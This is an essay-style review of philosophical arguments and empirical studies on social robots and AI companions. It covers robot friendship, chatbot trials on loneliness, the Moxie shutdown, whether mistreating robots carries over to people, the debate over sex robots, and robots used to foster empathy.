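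Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree that software doesn't love anyone, but argue that people can't be friends to it either. A friend wants the other to do well for the other's own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. A camel has one, because its heart and lungs work to keep it alive, whatever people want from it. Cars and chatbots can also be in good or bad condition, but only relative to what people want them for.

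Even if users care about the character they talk to rather than the program, that character is also a tool, because designers shaped it to meet human needs. Lott and Hasselberger imagine "Lamentbot", a chatbot that plays a desperately unhappy person so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, it would have broken the product without relieving anyone's misery.

This is the most effective of the three objections, because it also applies to people who admit that robots don't care about us. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker, for example, defends "e-friendship", in which only the human feels affection. Lott and Hasselberger deny that such affection can amount to a friend's care. However, they discuss only existing systems, so their argument doesn't rule out Danaher's hope for future robots. They also conclude that a technological fix for loneliness is a "conceptual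 confusion", since only real friendship cures loneliness and no tool can be a friend. That conclusion goes too far, because a tool such as a hearing aid may help someone keep the friends they have.

### Degrees of friendship and quasi-friendship

Helen Ryland takes a position between Danaher and these critics. In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021), she rejects the premise that friendship requires all of Aristotle's conditions. She thinks friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. She still requires mutual good will, and her evidence that robots have it is that designers build them to interact with people and not to harm them. Lott and Hasselberger answer that this doesn't show that the robots care, since the same could be said of a well-designed toaster.

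Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, keeps the strict conditions for friendship, that friends must love each other and recognise that they do, and denies that existing robots meet them. She calls some relationships with robots "quasi-friendships". These share outward features of friendship, such as gifts and kind words, and the person can imagine the rest. In her view, someone who believes the robot is a friend is deluded, while someone who knows it isn't but plays along is playing make-believe. Hornsby thinks both kinds of quasi-friendship may have significant value for some people, though less than human friendship, and that neither belongs in an ideal life.

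Ryland and Hornsby could agree about everything that happens between an old man and his robot and disagree only about whether to call it friendship. The word matters because relatives who accept that the robot is his friend may feel less obliged to visit.

### Would robots crowd out human friends?

Danaher considers two ways robots could cut people off from virtue friendship. Some people, especially in old age, might be left with only robots for company. Others might get used to undemanding robots and start treating human friends as sources of utility and pleasure too, much as critics of social media fear that exchanging "likes" makes people shallower offline.

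Danaher calls the first fear fanciful because he doesn't think anyone will force people to deal only with robots. But if care homes cut their staff, as the Sparrows predicted, residents could be left with only robots without anyone forcing them. Danaher's other point is stronger. Many people already avoid frail relatives because they find caring for them unpleasant, and it would be unfair to expect smaller younger generations to provide all the care.

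He also argues that robots could improve human friendships. Virtue friendship requires equality, which is hard to maintain when one person has to wash and feed the other. If a robot did some of this work, the two could be more equal. A man who could get to the toilet without calling his wife might find it easier to feel like her husband rather than her patient. But, as with the daughter's evening reports, much depends on who controls the robot.

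### What trials of AI companions have found

The best controlled evidence comes from chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends. This measure combined helpful and harmful effects, so the pattern is not evidence of harm. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

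Heavier chatbot use seems worse for people, but the evidence for this is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up slightly lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after adjustment for their starting levels. However, participants chose how much to use it, so people whose social lives were getting worse may have turned to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed companion users twice, links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced human contact, but this evidence is also observational.

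The largest effect on time with people comes from a trial that was not mainly about companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and had more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 people answered that survey. These effects are small and were self-reported by participants who knew they had given up AI.

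Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When they lost access to it, some began asking friends and colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. This complicates Danaher's argument about equality, because needing help can put people on an unequal footing but also gives them a reason to talk. A robot that answers people's questions and fetches things for them may reduce human contact even if nobody considers it a friend, as the Sparrows feared robot cleaners would.

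None of these trials used robots. Participants could work a computer or phone, and most were probably less isolated than a frail person living alone, who has less human company to lose. A robot's body encourages people to see it as human-like, so if Guingrich and Graziano are right about why effects differ, robots may affect relationships more strongly than chatbots, for better or worse. A robot can also start conversations between people, as the stroke patient's robot dog did, while people mostly use chatbots alone.

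Direct studies of robots are small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which the 30 who received a care robot improved more in loneliness, social isolation and depression than the other 30. Researchers who studied another robot, Hyodol, found no statistically significant change in loneliness. The robot may well have helped the 30 because they had so little company, but two months is too short to show whether their relatives began to visit less.

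### Moxie and the company behind the friend

The American company Embodied made Moxie, a robot designed especially for children with social and emotional difficulties. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reported that a prospective backer had withdrawn at short notice. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that the robot could not function without the company's cloud services, and offered a letter to help them explain this to their children. Some parents proposed paying much higher fees, and others suggested releasing the technology publicly or even buying the company, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*.

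The Sparrows worried that owners could switch off their robot companions. In this case a company controlled the switch, and families who wanted to keep the robot running could not do so after an investor backed out. A child can also lose a human friend, through illness or a move abroad, but that friendship doesn't depend on a company's funding.

Danaher's account of betrayal doesn't quite cover this case, because it concerns robots that conceal things from their users, and a company can go bankrupt without concealing anything. He describes manufacturers as outsiders to the bond between robot and user, but they could end it. If selling a robot as a friend creates duties of loyalty, those duties should include preparing for a shutdown, for instance by building a robot that still works without the company's servers. In a case study of the shutdown, Jonas, Tanaka and Su observe that companies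 often carefully design the first meeting between a person and a social robot but give far less attention to the parting.

When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the chatbot in 2023, one user compared it to losing a best friend. Lott and Hasselberger think it made sense for users to miss what the chatbot had given them, but not to worry on its behalf. Likewise, Moxie's shutdown could hurt a child who loved the robot even if nothing bad happened to the robot itself. Parents and regulators can therefore hold a robot's maker responsible for how it ends the service without first deciding whether the robot was a friend.

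## Does the way people treat robots affect how they treat one another?

Some people kick, insult and torment robots. In 2011 Kate Darling, who studies robots and law at the MIT Media Lab, suggested that societies might have reason to restrict this because, although robots feel nothing, people who get used to being cruel to them may become crueller to each other. Critics of sex robots similarly fear that someone used to a partner without wishes will disregard the wishes of human partners. Both fears assume that how someone treats robots affects how they treat people, but there is very little direct evidence that it does.

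### Kant's dog and the robot dinosaur

Immanuel Kant thought people have no duties to animals because animals are not rational. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) applies this argument to robots. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because it was expensive, but also because they don't want the child to kick cats or other children. A law against abusing social robots would teach everyone the same lesson.

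Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings, they become more likely to mistreat humans.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat humans.
3. So they ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

The first step is a prediction about behaviour, and the philosopher Paula Sweeney doubts it because people know that robots don't suffer. Unlike kicking a dog, kicking a robot doesn't get a man used to causing what he believes is pain.

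Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see than on what they believe. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), Darling describes a workshop she ran in Geneva that illustrates this. About 30 adults spent 45 minutes naming and dressing five Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs that whimper when someone dangles them by the tail. When Darling and her co-host told the groups to hit their robots, nobody would do so with any force. One woman took out her robot's batteries to spare it pain. A man struck his group's Pleo with a hatchet, but only after the hosts had threatened to destroy all five. Yet the participants agreed that the robots felt nothing, and most thought that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. Darling says the workshop wasn't science, but brain-imaging research suggests something similar. According to *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), seeing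 someone abuse a robot produces brain activity similar to, but weaker than, that produced by seeing violence against a person.

Carry-over also requires that repeatedly overriding such reactions weakens them, and that people then react less to human pain too. This is much less certain, because people can confine a habit to one setting. Surgeons learn to cut into bodies calmly without becoming indifferent when a friend is hurt. Violent video games are a closer comparison. Flattery reports that some studies link them to aggression and others don't, and that none has conclusively tied them to real-world violence. Robots might have a stronger effect because they are in the same room as the person hitting them, but Flattery reports no known study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans.

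### The mallet experiment

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) tested whether people feel empathy for robots by asking 101 participants to strike one with a mallet. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Some participants first watched it move, while others saw it lie still. Some then read a personal story about "Frank", who was friendly and liked the colour red. Others read that "this object" had got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since, and the rest read no story. This made six conditions, with 16 to 18 people in each.

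The researchers timed how long each person hesitated, and counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation. Participants then filled in a questionnaire. Among other things, it measured empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others.

| Group | Mean hesitation (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No story | 3.53 |
| Personal story | 5.44 |
| Story of past experience | 6.06 |
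| Moving robot | 4.84 |
| Still robot | 5.13 |
| High empathic concern | 6.39 |
| Low empathic concern | 3.55 |

People hesitated longer after either story, but the statistical support is weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the p-values were just under the usual 0.05 threshold (below 0.045 and 0.047). Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled them. Stories made a clearer difference when the robot lay still (6.45 seconds against 2.58), but this result came from a later subgroup analysis. The researchers had expected movement to affect hesitation, but it made no significant difference overall. Some participants disliked insects, which may have obscured an effect.

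The gap between people with high and low empathic concern has stronger statistical support (p < 0.005). It suggests that people hesitated at least partly out of compassion, and not just because they were reluctant to break something valuable. But participants answered the questionnaire after the striking task, and someone who had just refused to hit Frank might have described themselves as more compassionate. Darling and colleagues assumed that the experiment would not affect a test of lasting traits.

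If the researchers are right, compassionate people treat robots more gently. Their experiment can't show that hitting robots makes people callous, because they measured empathy only once and didn't observe how participants treated anyone afterwards. To test whether behaviour towards robots carries over to people, they would have to randomly assign participants to treat robots roughly or kindly, probably for weeks, and then observe how those participants treated other people. Darling herself writes that it is still an open question whether robots can change people's empathy.

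More recent studies have also mostly measured reactions to abuse. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 people answered questionnaires after watching one of three videos. One showed someone tearing the legs off a spider-like robot, and the other two showed people kicking and pushing robots, one two-legged and one humanoid. Because the videos showed different kinds of violence, it is hard to tell how much the robot's appearance affected people's reactions. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports that 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, and one warned that it could become a habit. This shows that some people believe the way we treat robots can carry over to how we treat one another, and suggests that norms of politeness may already extend to robots, though the sample is very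 small.

### Comparing robots with animals

Darling thinks people should compare robots with animals rather than humans. People have long lived and worked with animals whose abilities differ from their own, and these relationships have mostly added to human ones. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, she told Selinger (2021) that when dogs became part of American families, some psychologists feared that owners would have less warmth left for people. The psychologists were wrong about dogs, but robots may be different because they lack the needs that the Sparrows valued in pets.

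The history of animal protection has also made Darling more cautious about carry-over. Nineteenth-century campaigners could not persuade the public to protect animals for their own sake, so they argued that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. They had no evidence for this, but the argument caught on, partly because class prejudice made people ready to believe that the poor beat their animals and were a danger to everyone else. Researchers have since found that animal abuse and family violence often occur together, and many American states require officials who discover one to report it so that someone can check for the other. But Darling points out that animal abuse may be a sign of violence rather than a cause.

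The same may be true of robots. People with low empathic concern struck the Hexbug sooner, and they may also be harsher towards humans, without either behaviour causing the other. If a man tortures his robot dog, a social worker might have reason to check on his children, but taking away the robot would not necessarily make them safer. Protecting robots would protect people from violence only if mistreating robots makes people more violent towards one another.

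Lawmakers may protect some robots anyway. Darling observes that Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and that campaigns to save whales took off once the public had heard whale song. She expects robot laws to follow people's feelings in the same way. A drawback of such laws is that lawmakers would have to define "social robot" and "mistreatment" and limit what people may do with their own property. Flattery argues that anyone who accepts the Kantian argument also has a reason to avoid building robots that seem to suffer. Not building them would be simpler than policing how owners treat them.

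### The case against sex robots

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. She was responding to David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* drew on the relationship between prostitutes and their clients to explain why people would want sex with machines. Richardson argues that in prostitution the buyer treats the seller as a thing rather than a person. She says sex robots copy this relationship, and since most have female bodies, she expects them to strengthen the habit of treating women as objects for sale.

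This argument also depends on behavior carrying over from robots to people, because treating a machine as a thing is not a mistake. In *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017), Robert Sparrow tries to establish that connection by asking what sex with a robot represents. If designers build a realistic female robot that can refuse sex, some users will force it, acting out the rape of a woman. Sparrow thinks this may make real rape more likely. He also thinks it expresses disrespect for women and reveals a defect of character, whatever the consequences. But leaving out refusal doesn't clearly solve the problem, because a robot that never refuses may represent women as always willing. One maker has advertised a robot, Samantha, as losing interest when handled roughly. Some users might learn restraint from this, while others might treat it as an invitation to use force.

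Flattery answers that people react morally to robots even when they don't seem to be imagining a human victim, so the way they treat robots could carry over to people even if the robots don't represent people to them. Sparrow's point about disrespect is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any such effect. A racist caricature can insult people even if nobody who sees it behaves any worse. However, what an object expresses depends partly on its design and use, so the point counts more against a robot built for rape fantasies than against sex robots in general.

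Henrik Skaug Sætra, Danaher's co-author on technomoral change, argues in *Loving Robots Changing Love* that people can love robots but that this love is deficient. He borrows the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between love that fills a lack in the lover and love that values another person for who they are. Love of a robot is mostly the first kind, and if many people settled for that, they might come to expect no more of love between humans. Much human love also begins in need, but a human partner can object or leave, which forces the lover to take account of someone else.

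### The case for allowing them

Levy predicted that people would fall in love with robots, have sex with them and marry them, and would come to regard this as normal. Van Grunsven (2022) recounts in *Anticipating Sex Robots* that Levy considered this inevitable and mostly good. Many people have nobody to love, and he thought the world would be much happier if they could love robots. Like Danaher on friendship, he held that if a robot behaves in every way as if it likes someone, we can accept that it does. He even thought a robot might satisfy a person better than a human could, because it wouldn't be selfish or inhibited and could produce as much friction in the relationship as its owner wanted.

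Critics fear that this adjustability will make people impatient with human partners, but *Human–Robot Intimacy*, a 2024 review, presents this as a concern rather than a finding. Van Grunsven argues that both sides focus too much on whether sex robots would make good companions, and so overlook the data that connected machines collect about people's intimate lives. Darling has a similar priority. A Times Higher Education review of her book *The New Breed* quotes her as being less worried that a sex robot will replace someone's partner than that its maker will exploit the user.

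John Danaher, Brian Earp and Anders Sandberg defend sex robots on more modest grounds than Levy. They argue that Richardson's campaign has unclear aims and that a general campaign against sex robots would make sense only to people with very conservative views about sex, views that many of the campaign's supporters would reject. They accept that particular robots may raise legitimate concerns, which leaves room to restrict a robot designed for simulated rape while allowing others.

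Supporters also point to disabled and older people who want sex but have little chance of it. Under United Nations rules from 1993, disabled people should not be denied the opportunity to experience their sexuality, yet carers often treat both disabled and older people as if they had no desires. In the Netherlands and several other European countries, some organisations offer sexual services to disabled clients, but this leads to disputes about sex work and public money. A robot would avoid the dispute about sex work. It might also suit someone who can move very little, or an old man who has hidden being gay all his life.

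This is a strong argument against a ban, because it concerns people who are missing something now, while the harm from carry-over is conjectural. It is a weaker argument for making robots the standard solution. Some disabled people lack partners because of prejudice, or because their carers give them no privacy, and a robot changes neither. A care home that bought one might also stop helping residents to meet people. A resident who can't lift the machine would need a carer to position and clean it, which would leave the resident little privacy or dignity.

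### How design shapes the effect

In *A Semblance of Aliveness*, van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe (2019) examine the bodies of sex robots in search of a position between Levy's enthusiasm and Richardson's call for a ban. A human body shows feeling in many subtle ways, while a sex robot has only a few crude expressions. Human skin is a boundary that both protects a person and exposes them to others, so touching someone involves a vulnerability that a robot lacks.

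Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe argue that the same features of a sex robot could do harm or good. Someone who spends years with a robot whose expressions are easy to read may get out of practice at noticing a human partner's reluctance. But some autistic people might benefit from a partner with a narrower range of expressions. If so, a more lifelike robot would not be better for everyone, and whether a design helps would depend on whether its user goes on to relationships with people or stays with the robot. They offer this as a guide for research, since they knew of no studies of people interacting with sex robots.

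### What studies of doll owners show

Few people own a robot that moves and talks, so the closest evidence comes from owners of sex dolls. In a 2016 German survey of 2,000 people, 9% of men and 2% of women said they had used a sex doll, according to the 2020 review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*. The review covers 29 publications on dolls, but only 5 are empirical studies of actual or potential users. One of these surveyed 52 members of an international owners' forum, including six women. The respondents enjoyed sex with their dolls and did not have below-average mental health.

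*Child-like sex dolls*, a 2024 review that also covers research on owners of adult dolls, reports that most of these owners are middle-aged, single, heterosexual men with jobs, and that their psychosexual functioning does not differ fundamentally from other people's. About half regard the doll as a partner and the rest as a sex toy. Those who see it as a partner describe emotional attachment and better mental health, and some prefer it to a human partner. The doll may be replacing human relationships for them, but the surveys can't show whether they would otherwise have had any.

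Craig Harper, Rebecca Lievesley and Katie Wanless compared 158 sex doll owners with 135 people who did not own one. The owners reported less inclination towards sexual aggression, but they were more likely to see women as unknowable and the world as dangerous. The result does not support the fear that owners are more dangerous than other people. Their views of women and the world might have come from living with a doll, or might have been a reason for buying one.

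These surveys rely on volunteers describing themselves, and owners who despise women may be less willing to take part or to admit it. None measured whether people objectified women more after buying a doll than before. *Sex Doll Ownership*, a 2020 research agenda, found almost no empirical work on how dolls and robots affect their owners' attitudes and behaviour. Evidence from dolls is also a poor guide to the robots that concern Sparrow, which simulate desire or refusal.

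### Can robots make people more empathetic?

Robots might also lead people to treat each other better. Darling told Lalji, in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that she would like to find out whether robots could improve people's habits of empathy, as therapists hope animals can.

Shen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity*, sent Jibo, a tabletop robot, to people's homes and asked them to use it at least six times over two weeks. In each session, the participant told the robot a personal story. Software then picked three related stories from a collection of 1,568 by real people, and the robot summarised them and asked questions, such as how the narrator felt. Of the 40 people who finished, 19 were told that the stories came from other people, while 21 heard them as the robot's own experiences.

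In interviews, one participant said the robot's questions had prompted them to contact a friend, and another reported feeling more empathetic in general. Questionnaires showed larger gains in connection and in empathy towards the stories when the robot said they came from humans. Stories it claimed as its own seemed less believable, which fits Coggins's point that a robot has no life of its own to disclose.

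The study shows that people can feel closer to others after using a robot, but Shen and colleagues didn't observe how participants treated anyone. Every participant had a robot, so the same stories might have worked as well on paper. The robot helped by directing participants' attention to other people, so the results don't show that being kind to a robot makes anyone kinder to humans.
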